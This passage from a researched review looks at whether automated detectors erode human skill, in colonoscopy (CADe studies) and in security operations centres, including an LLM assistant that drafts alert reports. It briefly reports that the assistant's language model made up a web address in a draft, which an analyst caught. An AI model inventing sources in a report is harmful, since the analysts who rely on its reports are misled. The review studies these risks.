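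Budzyń and colleagues used the same figures to question earlier trials of CADe. In the months after CADe was introduced, the ADR was 22.4% without it and 25.3% with it, which on its own suggests a benefit, but the unaided ADR had been higher than either the previous autumn. If using CADe weakens unaided detection, trials may exaggerate its benefit because the endoscopists' unaided performance has already declined. In this study, though, the difference between 22.4% and 25.3% is small enough to be due to chance.

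Even if CADe caused the fall, loss of skill is not the most likely reason. These very experienced endoscopists did almost half of their colonoscopies unaided and had used CADe for about three months. In the meta-analysis of procedural skills, even people who stopped practising entirely took more than six months to lose half of their gain in accuracy.

A change of habit could take effect much faster. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who rely on CADe become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using such a system. An endoscopist who is used to waiting for the system to draw a box on the screen may keep waiting when the system is off.

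Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the study. They suggest that endoscopists may spend less effort scanning the image and more on other tasks, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel. That might help while CADe is on. But if it had helped them find more adenomas, the ADR with CADe should have risen above the earlier 28.4%, and it did not.

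The adenoma detection rate (ADR) does not count false alarms, such as harmless tissue that an endoscopist removes, so a drop in it cannot show whether endoscopists have lost skill or become stricter about what they remove.

### CADe introduced and then removed

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested unaided detection after removing CADe altogether. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies before CADe was introduced, while using it and after it was removed. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

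The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp that looked 5 mm or larger. The experienced group's rate was 28.3% before CADe, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The decline from before CADe to after its removal was not significant (odds ratio 0.93, 0.76 to 1.12).

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues, experienced group |
|---|---|---|
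| Endoscopists | 19 | 6 |
| Unaided colonoscopies, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,075 and 1,045 |
| Measure | At least one adenoma, confirmed in the laboratory | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, judged by eye |
| Rate before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
| Odds ratio | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), adjusted | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), unadjusted |
| Timing of the later test | While CADe was in use on other days | After its removal |
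| Colonoscopies with CADe per endoscopist | About 39 | About 181 |

These results conflict less than they appear to. The two intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, and chance alone would produce a gap this wide between the odds ratios about 7% of the time. With a starting rate of 28.3%, the Norwegian interval corresponds to a later rate between about 23% and 31%. This range excludes a fall as large as the central Polish estimate, but it includes a fall of five percentage points, which would be serious for a clinic.

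The Norwegian odds ratio for experienced endoscopists is not adjusted for changes in the mix of patients. After CADe was removed, a smaller share of patients came for surveillance after earlier polyps or cancer, a group in which polyps are common. At the study's detection rates, this change alone would lower the overall rate by about 0.8 percentage points, most of the 1.1-point fall. Adjusting for it would therefore probably have moved the odds ratio closer to 1.

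The studies' different measures may also help explain their different results. If endoscopists become worse at spotting tiny adenomas, the ADR will fall, but a count of polyps of 5 mm or more may not. The Polish endoscopists' steady rate of advanced adenomas fits this explanation. Both studies could then be right, and the loss of skill would be real but less harmful than the drop in ADR suggests. The Norwegian measure is also imperfect, because endoscopists judge polyp size by eye and may not always agree.

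Pedersen and colleagues emphasise the timing of the test. The Polish endoscopists were still using CADe on other days, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped, so a temporary effect could have worn off in the Norwegian group. The amount of use supports a temporary effect over a lasting loss of skill. If lost practice were the cause, the Norwegian experts should have declined more, because they did between four and five times as many colonoscopies with CADe as the Polish endoscopists. However, the Polish count leaves out screening examinations and the first weeks.

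However, CADe did not measurably help the experienced Norwegians while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it effectively, and note that the sound signal disturbed some endoscopists. Doctors who ignore a detector do not come to depend on it, so their unchanged performance is weak evidence about doctors who do. In the Danish trial, the same brand of software raised experts' ADR from 47.3% to 59.9%, so a group like that would provide a better test of dependence.

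The less experienced endoscopists did benefit, with detection rising from 31.9% to 39.5% while CADe was on. After its removal the rate was 36.3%, so the group's average kept more than half of the gain. This was partly because the three of the seven who had found the fewest polyps from the start contributed less to the average, doing only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, compared with 91 to 112 each in the first. The other four went from 37.5% before CADe to 38.8% afterwards. The whole group's unadjusted odds ratio was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34), which is compatible with a sizeable loss or a sizeable gain.

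The phases also came in a fixed order. On average, the less experienced endoscopists did their last-phase colonoscopies about a year and a half after their first-phase ones, and they would normally improve in that time. Their steady results could therefore hide a loss of skill that ordinary experience had offset. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues has the same problem. It found that unaided detection did not decline after CADe was introduced, and that the endoscopists with the highest detection rates kept improving. Pedersen and colleagues warn that the long period makes this hard to interpret.

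### Evidence of learning

CADe might also teach people to detect polyps, because its boxes show trainees what they overlooked. Orzeszko and colleagues compared three endoscopists who had trained with CADe and three who had trained without it, using each one's first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all unaided. The CADe-trained group had an ADR of 35.5%, compared with 30.3% for the other group. The CADe-trained group also found sessile lesions, which lie flat against the bowel wall and are easy to miss, in more patients (12.5% against 7.1%).

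This result, from a direct test of unaided work, is the opposite of what people worried about "never-skilling" would expect. Orzeszko and colleagues think the alerts taught trainees to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. Consistent with this, the CADe-trained group took about a minute longer to withdraw the endoscope, although 38% of the withdrawal times were missing.

The study included 6,000 patients but compared only three endoscopists with three others. If endoscopists' ADRs typically vary by five percentage points around the average, whatever their training, two random groups of three would differ by at least five points about a fifth of the time. The study was also retrospective, so the groups may have differed in talent or teaching before anyone used CADe.

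*The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate* (Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger difference at an Austrian hospital. Trainees using CADe had an ADR of 42.9%, compared with 21.5% for trainees in earlier years, before CADe. Because the 42.9% was measured with CADe in use, the difference shows how much help the trainees got, not how much they learned. A trainee who copied every correct box without learning anything would show the same improvement.

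Other software, known as computer-aided diagnosis, estimates whether a polyp the endoscopist has found is an adenoma or harmless. The endoscopist judges the polyp by its appearance, and a laboratory later determines whether that judgment was right. In *Upskilling of optical diagnosis performance over time with computer assisted diagnosis use*, Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues (2026) followed 30 endoscopists in Montreal from 2021 to 2025. When endoscopists used the software, their odds of being right rose by 3.4% a month. Without it, the odds rose by 1.1% a month, which was not statistically significant.

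Oleksiw and colleagues conclude that the software may help endoscopists improve. The endoscopists may instead have learned when to trust the software, which would raise their aided accuracy without improving their own diagnostic skill. The unaided diagnoses can't show which happened, because they combine results from endoscopists who used the software with results from the 12 of 30 who never did. To find out whether users' own skill improved, the researchers would need to compare the same people's unaided accuracy before and after using the software.

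### A trial that could settle the matter

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist works for a period with CADe and a period without, in random order. This design compares each endoscopist's performance with and without CADe, which is useful because endoscopists differ so much. But if CADe does lasting damage to their skill, those who use it first will still be affected during their unaided period, and the comparison will understate the harm.

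A more reliable design would randomly assign endoscopists to start using CADe either immediately or after a year. Researchers would measure both groups' unaided detection beforehand and again during the same weeks throughout the year, so a suspended screening programme or a busy winter would affect both groups. The trial would have to randomise endoscopists rather than patients. ACCEPT randomised patients, which exposed every endoscopist to CADe and left no unexposed group for comparison.

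The timing of the tests could distinguish a habit of waiting for CADe's on-screen box from lost skill. Endoscopists who started early would have regular unaided days while using CADe, then several months without it. If their detection fell on the unaided days but recovered within a few weeks after CADe was removed, the cause would probably be habit. A deficit that lasted for months would suggest lost skill.

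Clinics would assign patients to endoscopists at random and keep the number of colonoscopies per day steady. Laboratory results would confirm the adenomas, and researchers would record their size, the withdrawal time and any harmless tissue removed. To measure the hit rate, a second endoscopist could immediately re-examine some of the patients. All the endoscopists could also look for polyps in the same set of recorded videos, including harmless stretches, so that researchers could calculate d′. People may try harder in a test than at work, so the videos could not replace the unaided days with real patients.

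The trial would also have to check that endoscopists detect more with CADe on, because otherwise it could not show what happens to people who depend on it. Trainees would need a separate comparison, in which researchers randomly assign them to learn with or without CADe and then test all of them unaided. Some patients would have to go without CADe, and critics of the Polish study said this might disadvantage them. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues point out that many observational studies found no benefit from CADe.

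Such a trial would need many more endoscopists than either study had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in ADR from 28.4% to 22.4%, it would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies per group if all were independent. But colonoscopies by the same endoscopist tend to have similar results. If endoscopists' underlying ADRs vary by about six percentage points and each does 100 test colonoscopies, the trial would need about 24 endoscopists per group. Detecting a fall half as large would take nearly 100 per group, although the measurements taken beforehand would reduce both numbers.

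## Field studies of analysts in security operations centres

Security researchers have mostly interviewed analysts in security operations centres (SOCs) or worked alongside them. They have no equivalent of the adenoma counts that colonoscopy researchers could compare before and after a detector was introduced, because an intrusion that everybody misses may never be discovered.

### The path of an alarm

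*99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), reports interviews with 21 people in seven SOCs in Britain, Bulgaria and India. It describes a SOC that monitors the network of a business selling a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, and attackers try to slip such commands into websites. A detection rule searches network traffic for those words, so every sale triggers a false alarm.

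In most SOCs, a central system processes the signal from a rule like this before an analyst sees it. The system combines the signal with signals from other tools, the network's logs and stored facts about its machines, and turns some of these combinations into alarms. An analyst opens the alarm, checks what was running on the server and whether the activity is still going on, and decides whether it is an attack. For the drop table, the analyst needs to read the text and know something about what the customer sells.

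Before an analyst sees an alarm, people have already made judgments in writing the rule, choosing which logs to collect and deciding how much activity counts as normal. More judgments follow if the analyst escalates the alarm. Five of the seven SOCs belonged to outside companies that monitor their customers' networks, and a lead analyst at one of them said his team could only notify the customer, who then decided what to do. An escalated alarm may also get no response from the next team, as happened at the US retailer Target in 2013.

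How readily an analyst reports an alarm depends partly on who will complain. One engineer said that most analysts at outside companies were afraid not to report an alarm, so they reported a lot to be safe. Some SOCs also judge analysts by how many tickets they close (a ticket is the record of one alarm), which rewards quick decisions. The share of alarms an analyst reports can therefore change without any change in skill.

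A wrong dismissal usually does more harm than a wrong escalation. *REFINE* (2026), which describes an AI agent that dismisses harmless alarms automatically, explains that a harmless alarm the agent fails to close stays in the human queue, while a real one that it closes leaves an intruder undetected. The agent must therefore catch every real threat, and its design aims for overall accuracy only within that limit. Checking that it misses none requires a set of alarms whose true causes are known, and finding those causes is the analysts' job.

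### Harmless alarms of two kinds

The title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper comes from a lead analyst who estimated that 99% of his team's alarms were false positives and said that they still had to look at them. In a separate survey of 20 practitioners, one respondent said that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) cite measurements from a large SOC where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. That figure includes alerts that nobody investigates.

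Alahmadi and colleagues found that analysts distinguish two kinds of harmless alarm. They call it a false alarm when the tool reports something that has not happened. One analyst used the term "benign trigger" for an alarm that correctly reports what the tool's rule describes but has a legitimate cause. For example, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java, which attackers can exploit, may go off constantly at a company that knowingly runs old Java because its other software needs it. Both kinds are false alarms in the broader sense used so far, since neither involves an attack. The analysts thought most of their harmless alarms were benign triggers.

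A badly written rule should be rewritten. The Java rule works as intended, so rewriting it would only stop it from finding old Java elsewhere. Instead, the company can update its software, or the SOC can record an exception for the machines concerned. If a rule is bad, making an exception for one customer leaves it in place for all the others, while weakening a good rule makes it miss real cases.

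The "drop table" alert falls somewhere between the two. The rule matched the words it was written to match, but in this case they weren't a command. The SOC could not switch the rule off, because it also catches real attacks. A better rule would check whether the words appear where a database could execute them.

Extra evidence can remove harmless alarms without losing the hits that a higher threshold would lose. When legitimate activity triggers an alarm, that evidence is often in facts about the business rather than in the network traffic. Exempting a machine from such alarms carries a risk, however. One incident responder explained that this kind of legitimate activity looks just like malware, so an attacker using an exempted machine could go unnoticed.

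Faulty data can also set off a harmless alarm, in which case the data source needs repair. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of AI agents that sorts harmless alarms into benign activity, flawed rules, data errors and undetermined cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the system scored 0.86 at recognising alarms that needed no action but only 0.69 at identifying the reason. Four of the paper's seven authors work for a security company. If the result holds elsewhere, a SOC could automate many dismissals but might still need people to work out what to correct.

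### What analysts believe about their own detection

Of the 20 practitioners in Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, 18 agreed that detection and preliminary analysis need a human, and 14 agreed that analysts can catch anomalies that automated systems miss. The survey collected practitioners' beliefs about their own work and did not test how well they could find attacks, with or without their tools.

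The respondents' answers suggest that they can see few of the real events their tools miss. Fourteen said that their tools often raised false alarms, and only two disagreed. Five agreed that the tools often missed real events, six disagreed and nine were neutral.

The sample was small and not random. The researchers reached analysts through senior staff, some of whom asked to see the survey questions first, and they interviewed several employees of one SOC together. Employees recruited or interviewed this way may be reluctant to admit that they skip checks. The interviews are more convincing about how analysts settle particular alarms, because the examples are specific.

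### Knowing the network and the business

In one SOC, analysts saw a flood of a kind of traffic that computers use to test connections. The networking team, who sat next to them, did not know what it was. The cause was a new security tool that somebody had installed without telling the SOC. Elsewhere, an analyst investigated a network that had gone silent on a Friday before realising that the customer had a different working week. Another team spent time investigating heavy traffic to an unfamiliar company, which their customer had recently bought.

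To settle these cases, the analysts needed to know the organisation's machines, working hours and recent changes. General security training would not have been enough for any of them, and knowledge of an organisation goes out of date. This knowledge also helps analysts notice missing signals. One manager described asking customers whether they had changed a server that had "gone quiet", and the customers often had to go and check.

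Outside companies find it harder to gain this knowledge because their customers decide which logs to share. Analysts on government work may lack the clearance to see a diagram of the network they are protecting.

Analysts also use local knowledge when they tune rules. They review past alarms with the customer, remove noise and write new rules for particular threats. One analyst described a constant conflict between having a rule for every new threat and having time to follow up the alarms. Several trusted their own rules more than vendors' rules, partly because vendors often do not explain why a rule fired. Writing rules may also give analysts practice at correction work that a finished product would take away, though the interviews did not test this.

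Analysts share knowledge through written procedures, called playbooks, and through conversation. In one small SOC, an analyst who was unsure about an alarm turned round and asked the manager. According to *Toss If Perishable* (2026), an ethnographic study of SOC training, senior analysts rely less on playbooks than beginners do, and analysts who cannot move past them are likely to stagnate and leave. The study distinguishes skill with a particular tool, which can fade when someone changes jobs, from the reasoning needed to investigate an incident. The training scenarios in the study aim to teach that reasoning.

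### An AI companion in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how two doctoral students worked for about 14 months as first-line analysts in the SOC of a large US university and built an AI assistant around that work. Most of the SOC's analysts were also students, who worked 10 to 20 hours a week for one or two years.

The assistant, called the Companion, uses a language model to investigate a ticket. It looks up a suspicious internet address in outside databases, searches the logs for the machine that contacted it, identifies the machine's owner and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It can't change anything on the network. The analyst decides what to do with the draft and remains responsible for the ticket.

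Other analysts could use the Companion on any tickets they chose during the last four months. Managers offered it only to people with at least six months' experience, who were more likely to notice wrong information. Six analysts used it on the 108 tickets the researchers analysed, and three of the six handled 100 of those tickets.

Analysts reused at least part of the draft's text on 98 tickets and kept it word for word on 35 of them. They were more willing to change the verdict.

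| Companion's draft verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst closed as uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

Local knowledge explains many of the changes. Of the 26 uncertain drafts that analysts closed as benign, 15 involved the same kind of alarm, which flags a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. That would be suspicious on a company network, but the analysts knew that students routinely set up such connections. An attacker could use the same service, though, and the analysts' usually correct assumption would then help the attacker.

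In seven cases the Companion's draft classified the activity as malicious and the analyst classified it as benign. Banstola and colleagues judged only one of these a clear error by the Companion, which had treated a malware sample mentioned in the alarm's background notes as if it were on the university's machine. Either classification was defensible in the other six cases. The firewall had already blocked the traffic in four of these six.

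### How closely the analysts checked

Banstola and colleagues see these results as easing some of the worry that analysts trust AI too much. The analysts disagreed with a third of the verdicts, and on 12 tickets they supplied facts about the device, user or traffic that the Companion had failed to find. One analyst asked where a web address in a draft came from and discovered that the language model had made it up.

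The top row of the table, however, matters most for misses, and it shows that the analysts agreed with the Companion on all 38 tickets it called benign. Of the 36 verdicts they changed, they moved 34 towards "benign" and two towards "malicious". They also removed the recommended action from about a third of the reports and never added a stronger one. These changes may well have been right, given how rare attacks are. But nobody independently reinvestigated the 38 tickets that both had called benign. If one ticket in 100 were a real attack, there would be a 68% chance that 38 randomly chosen tickets contained none, so the analysts would probably have agreed on all 38 whether or not they checked them carefully.

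The analysts rarely used the Companion until the researchers made it attach screenshots of each source it had consulted. Before that change, one analyst had insisted on repeating every search by hand. The analysts used the Companion on three of the analysed tickets in the first four weeks and on 105 afterwards. By the last four weeks, it was handling about 48% of the SOC's tickets.

A screenshot is good evidence that a search took place and returned a certain result, since the language model cannot produce one itself, but it doesn't show whether the Companion ran the right searches. An analyst who reads only the attached screenshots may overlook a log that the Companion never opened, much as a radiologist may overlook a tumour that detection software has not marked. Analysts did some searching themselves, adding their own screenshots on 51 tickets. After starting an investigation, they sent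 the Companion a further message on only 17 tickets.

Many analysts also rewrote the Companion's standing instructions to match their own routines and preferred layout. Drafts written under these personal instructions had a median similarity of 98% to the final report, compared with 70% under the original instructions. Two reports written separately about the same incident score about 50% on this measure, because they share names and addresses. The drafts may have become more accurate, or only closer to what the analyst wanted to read.

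The Companion was an unofficial experiment that the analysts used at their own risk, and Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that trust might change if management approved it. The researchers also built the tool and worked alongside its users, which may have made criticism awkward.

### Time saved and practice lost

The three main users thought that the Companion saved them 30% to 50% of their time. One had a median of 7.6 minutes per ticket and had estimated about 15 minutes by hand. Another had a median of 9.9 minutes and had estimated 10 to 20 by hand. The third had a median of 20.6 minutes, which was within that analyst's estimate for complex tickets but well above the 8 minutes estimated for routine ones. The SOC did not record how long analysts spent on tickets without the Companion, so the savings are based on the analysts' memory.

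One of the analysts said that the time saved went into analysing tickets in more depth, and later said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." By Bainbridge's reasoning, the first remark is encouraging because deeper analysis is also practice. The second describes someone who no longer gathers evidence by hand, at least on tickets.

Banstola and colleagues describe the SOC as a place where students learn through the work, but they did not test what the students knew before or after using the Companion, so its effect on their learning is unknown. All six users had learned to investigate tickets before it arrived, and four months would have been a short time to see that skill decline. The study provides even less evidence about beginners, because the managers did not let them use the tool.

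### Where senior analysts would learn

SOCs commonly divide analysts into tiers. The first tier triages alarms, the second investigates incidents and the third hunts for intruders that no alarm has revealed. People often start in the first tier and learn what normal activity looks like as they move up. If software takes over triage, the third tier may eventually run short of recruits who know the network.

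The loss depends on what students learn from triage. A student who spends 15 hours a week on tickets for 50 weeks, at 15 minutes each, handles 3,000 tickets. If one in 100 is a real attack, the student sees about 30 attacks and 2,970 harmless events. Many of the harmless events are repeats, and the student probably learns very little from the fifteenth alarm about the same student service.

Suppose software correctly closes 90% of the harmless tickets. The student could then see the same 30 attacks in 327 tickets, with far more time to study each one. This might be better training for recognising attacks, and the vigilance experiments suggest that early practice with frequent signals helps people later. But the student would see far fewer ordinary events, and the university's analysts were able to overrule the Companion because they were familiar with ordinary events. To compensate, a SOC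 could have beginners work a share of the routine tickets by hand, or give them cases that the software has already closed.

Employers have started to change entry-level work, according to surveys, but the extent of the change is unclear. In SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), a survey of 947 managers and recruiters, 74% said that AI was affecting the size or structure of their security teams, but only 16% reported a cut in headcount. Among organisations whose roles had changed, 32% had reduced SOC and security analyst roles, more than had reduced any other kind of role. According to SC Media, the presenters said that such a reduction could mean a hiring freeze or merged roles, without layoffs.

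James Lyne, who heads SANS, warned that if too few people learn the foundations now, "we won't have seniors and experts later". SANS sells security training, so it has an interest in this warning, but the hiring figures also support it. Respondents had the most trouble filling posts that require more than 15 years' experience and very little trouble filling entry-level ones. An employer that cuts junior posts will not feel the shortage for years, and may then try to hire seniors trained elsewhere.

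Staff who learned the work by hand may also leave SOCs sooner than they leave hospitals. In the *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), staff most commonly stayed for three to five years, and only 4% of respondents chose ten years or more. The endoscopists in the Polish study had decades of experience. Bainbridge's worry about later generations of operators could therefore apply to a SOC within a few years after it automates triage.

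In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) found that 79% of 444 respondents used AI or machine learning, but only 36% had made it part of a defined workflow. He warns of analysts who produce results they cannot validate. The survey asked respondents about their practices but did not test their skills, so it cannot show how common such analysts are.

### Gartner's forecast

Pete Shoard, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, predicted in Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* (2025) that 75% of SOC teams will see their foundational security analysis skills erode by 2030. He blames business leaders who push for automation to save money.

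The article gives no survey, model or test behind the number, and doesn't define erosion. A team might count as affected because one member had become slower at reading logs, or because nobody could investigate an alarm without software. Without a stated criterion, nobody could check in 2030 whether the forecast had come true. A summary of a later Gartner report, *SOC automation challenges and the reality of AI integration* (2025), says teams already face "eroding security skills", but also gives no figures.

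Shoard also expects human expertise to concentrate at vendors and outsourcing companies. If so, some skills would move to another employer rather than disappear. However, Alahmadi and colleagues' interviews suggest that knowledge of a particular organisation would transfer poorly, since outside analysts often lacked the logs, diagrams and news of changes they needed to judge an alarm.

### The missing measurement

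No published study appears to have measured how well the same SOC analysts detect threats unaided over months or years of working with an automated system. The claim that automation erodes their skill is therefore based on theory, evidence from other occupations, and reports from analysts and managers.

Ordinary SOC records can't show whether analysts' skill has changed. In Crowley's 2026 survey, 70% of respondents reported the number of incidents handled, which has been the most common measure for ten years. That number can rise because analysts have improved or because there are more attacks, and it excludes attacks that nobody noticed.

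Research on new tools does not provide the measurement either. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for screening alarms and found that only a small subset had evidence from working SOCs. *ContextBuddy* (2025), for instance, describes an aid for investigating alarms that its developers tested on non-experts, leaving tests with real analysts for later work.

*SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a method that could be used for such a study, which is to plant imitation attacks in a SOC's data and record whether analysts report them. In its trial, the odds of finding a planted attack were about three times as high with one tool configuration as with another. Repeating a test like this on the same analysts over several years, with the automated triage switched off, would show whether their unaided detection was declining. The university SOC could have begun such tests when the Companion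 went offline for maintenance, as it sometimes did. The analysts asked when it would be back, but nobody tested how well they detected attacks in the meantime.

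## Interviews and experiments on interpretability in the choice of tools

Analysts at the university security centre rarely used their AI companion until it attached screenshots of its sources, and the analysts Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed also wanted alarms to come with explanations. Interpretability, meaning how far a person can understand why a detector gave its output, affects whether people accept a tool. Interviews are a good way to study this effect, but testing whether an explanation helps people notice that the tool is wrong requires an experiment in which the tool makes known errors.

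### One alarm explained in five ways

People can read some detectors directly, such as a rule or a short decision tree, which is a series of a few yes-or-no questions. With these detectors, an analyst can read the same calculation that set off the alarm. A neural network combines thousands of numbers in a way nobody can follow, so a second program has to produce an explanation afterwards, and that explanation only approximates what the network did.

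Eriksson and Grov, in *Towards XAI in the SOC* (2022), made a rule-based alarm and a machine-learning alarm for a port scan, in which someone sends connection requests to a computer to find out which services it runs. The rule raises an alarm when one address sends more than 50 requests in a second. For the other alarm, they trained a small neural network to recognise scans and explained its output with SHAP, a widely used method that replaces some of the inputs with random values and records how much the network's score changes. In their illustration, the score is 0.6 or 0.7 when the port numbers or the destination are random but 0.1 when the source address is random, so the source address must matter a great deal. SHAP averages such changes over many combinations of inputs and gives each input a share of the score.

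| Form of explanation | What the analyst reads | How the analyst could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable rule | More than 50 connection requests from 10.0.0.99 in one second | Count the requests in the traffic record |
| Highlighted features | IPv6 packet with no further header (0.18), time-to-live of 254 (0.14), receive window of 0 (0.09) | The record contains the values, but not why they would point to an attack |
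| Confidence score | 90% likely to be an attack | Count how many earlier alarms with this score were real |
| Similar past cases | Resembles three scans from last month | Open the three records and compare them |
| Prose | 10.0.0.99 is looking for services to attack on 10.0.0.100 | Ask who runs 10.0.0.99 and whether they had permission to scan |

The rule and the highlighted features come from two similar alarms in Eriksson and Grov's work. The other rows are invented, but the confidence score and the similar cases are modelled on examples that Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues showed to security practitioners in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023).

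Ten people who worked in or with a SOC compared Eriksson and Grov's alarms. They found the rule easier to understand, as would be expected of people used to rules, and thought that the network's alarm required more knowledge. They expected neither alarm to save time, but nobody measured this. One was pleased that the highlighted features included values they would never have thought of checking. Many wanted to know how the network worked in general, not only why it had flagged this traffic. This surprised Eriksson and Grov, who had planned to hide such details from analysts.

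Highlighting can also add very little. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) describes how eight explanation methods would treat one log entry, a failed password for an invalid user called "admin". All eight pick out some mixture of the failed password, the invalid user, the name and the source address, which anyone can already read in the entry. The paper also sketches an explanation with facts from outside the entry: the same address has tried other machines, no "admin" account exists on this one, and the pattern matches a known attack campaign. An analyst could look up each of these facts, and any of them might change the decision.

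### What practitioners want from a tool

Mink and colleagues interviewed 18 people in 2021 and 2022. Seven were managers and only two were security analysts, so the interviews may be better evidence of how organisations choose tools than of how analysts work with them.

Mink and colleagues concluded that correct classification was still a key obstacle to security teams' use of machine learning. Researchers had commonly assumed that the teams held back because they couldn't understand it. Neither the interview counts nor the reasons given for rejecting a tool show which problem matters more. Ten of the 18 interviewees named effectiveness as a factor in their choice, and ten named usability, which includes understanding the output. A developer said that people don't want to use a security tool if they can't explain its mistakes, while others said that they or their customers would reject one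 that raised too many false alarms.

Practitioners were much more forgiving of misses. They reasoned that every tool misses something and that another tool might catch it. This is sensible when the tools fail on different cases, but it biases the choice of tool, because a buyer sees every false alarm and hardly any of the misses. The detector in the 10,000-case example had 398 false alarms and 5 misses. If its maker raised the threshold until only 1% of harmless cases set it off, false alarms would fall to about 100 and misses would rise to 12. A buyer who tried both versions would notice about 300 fewer false alarms and probably none of the seven extra misses.

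Thirteen of the 18 thought machine-learning tools had poor usability, while only two mentioned usability problems with rules. But rules were hard to read when they were complex or somebody else had written them. One manager said that when a rule's alarm made no sense, his staff looked for the rule's author to ask what it meant. A rule such as "more than 50 requests in a second" is clear about what it counts, but only its author may know why the limit is 50. A researcher who used both kinds of tool checked them in much the same way, by running them on old data and looking for false alarms.

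Of the 18 participants, between 14 and 16 thought each of the four kinds of explanation they saw for machine-learning output would help. Ten wanted to use explanations to check the model, and nine wanted to use them to understand the event itself. No one mentioned using confidence scores to understand the event, since a score of 90% doesn't show what the attacker did. The same manager compared machine learning to a car's engine warning light, which shows that something is wrong but leaves the driver to work out what. He wanted to know who was attacking, and which addresses and ports to block. He also recognised that wrong advice to block something can do more damage than a wrong explanation of an alarm.

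Rastogi and colleagues heard similar requests when they interviewed 24 SOC analysts after a survey of 248. During triage, the analysts wanted a short reason and a next step, and skipped the detailed feature scores. Those who investigated incidents wanted to see how several alarms fitted together. The researchers drew a curve in which trust rises with the amount of explanation, then falls when there is too much detail. The curve is a reasonable summary of what the analysts told them, but they built it by rating the analysts' statements, so it has no measured peak that a designer could aim for.

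Their other main finding was that analysts were willing to accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. This is more worrying than they make it sound. One analyst said that extra information that was right 60% of the time would still save time about 60% of the time, and that analysts would learn from experience when to believe it. That may be true of alarms that someone later investigates, but an analyst who wrongly dismisses an alarm usually doesn't learn of the mistake.

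### Scores that people misread or ignore

A study with the US Navy shows what can happen when people have to act on a score they don't understand. Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, watched six Navy analysts use two tools for 75 minutes each while the researchers attacked a simulated network of about 1,000 addresses. One tool rated files from 1 (harmless) to 10 (malicious). The other, Situ, rated how unusual each flow of traffic was.

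The researchers explained Situ's scores beforehand and took questions, but only one analyst later claimed to understand how the tool calculated them. Some took "unusual" to mean "malicious". Another ignored high scores whenever the amount of data was small. On average, 57% of the conclusions that analysts drew with Situ reported an attack where the activity was harmless, compared with 28% with the file tool.

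The analyst who claimed to understand the scores identified four attack actions with Situ, more than anyone else, and had the lowest share of false conclusions (three out of seven). The same analyst did worst of the six with the file tool, so general ability probably does not explain the good result with Situ, but this evidence comes from one person in one session. The comparison between the tools is also uneven, because deciding whether unusual traffic is an attack is harder than reading a verdict on a file. The file tool always displayed a confidence of 100%, which led one analyst to ask why anyone should believe it.

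The analysts nevertheless liked both tools. When asked whether they would use Situ at work, they made only positive comments, although more than half of the conclusions they had reached with it were wrong. Their enthusiasm would have been a poor guide for choosing between the tools.

Acceptance in a trial doesn't guarantee use afterwards either. Slavova and Zhauniarovich (2025), in *We Really Need the Help of AI*, interviewed six analysts, six data scientists and three leaders at a large international bank whose security staff seldom used their AI tools. Analysts distrusted the tools and found their output hard to interpret, and some people worried about their jobs. One analyst said that the data scientists had announced a finished model without telling the analysts what it was for. Another recalled models that created a lot of extra work and gave bad results, and that the team dropped after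 years of effort.

Slavova and Zhauniarovich list poor interpretability as one of several causes of those models' failure, along with scattered data and weak support from management, so a better explanation would not have rescued the models. They say that they inferred the causal links by reasoning and did not test them. A data scientist suspected that analysts were afraid to admit that they weren't using all the models. This matters for surveys of a detector's users, because analysts with that fear will probably say the explanations are useful if a manager asks them in a meeting.

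### Explanations in prose

Tools based on language models can write their reasons in sentences, as the university's companion did in its draft reports. This suits the interviewees' requests because prose can connect several alarms and suggest what to do next, but it reads just as smoothly when it is false.

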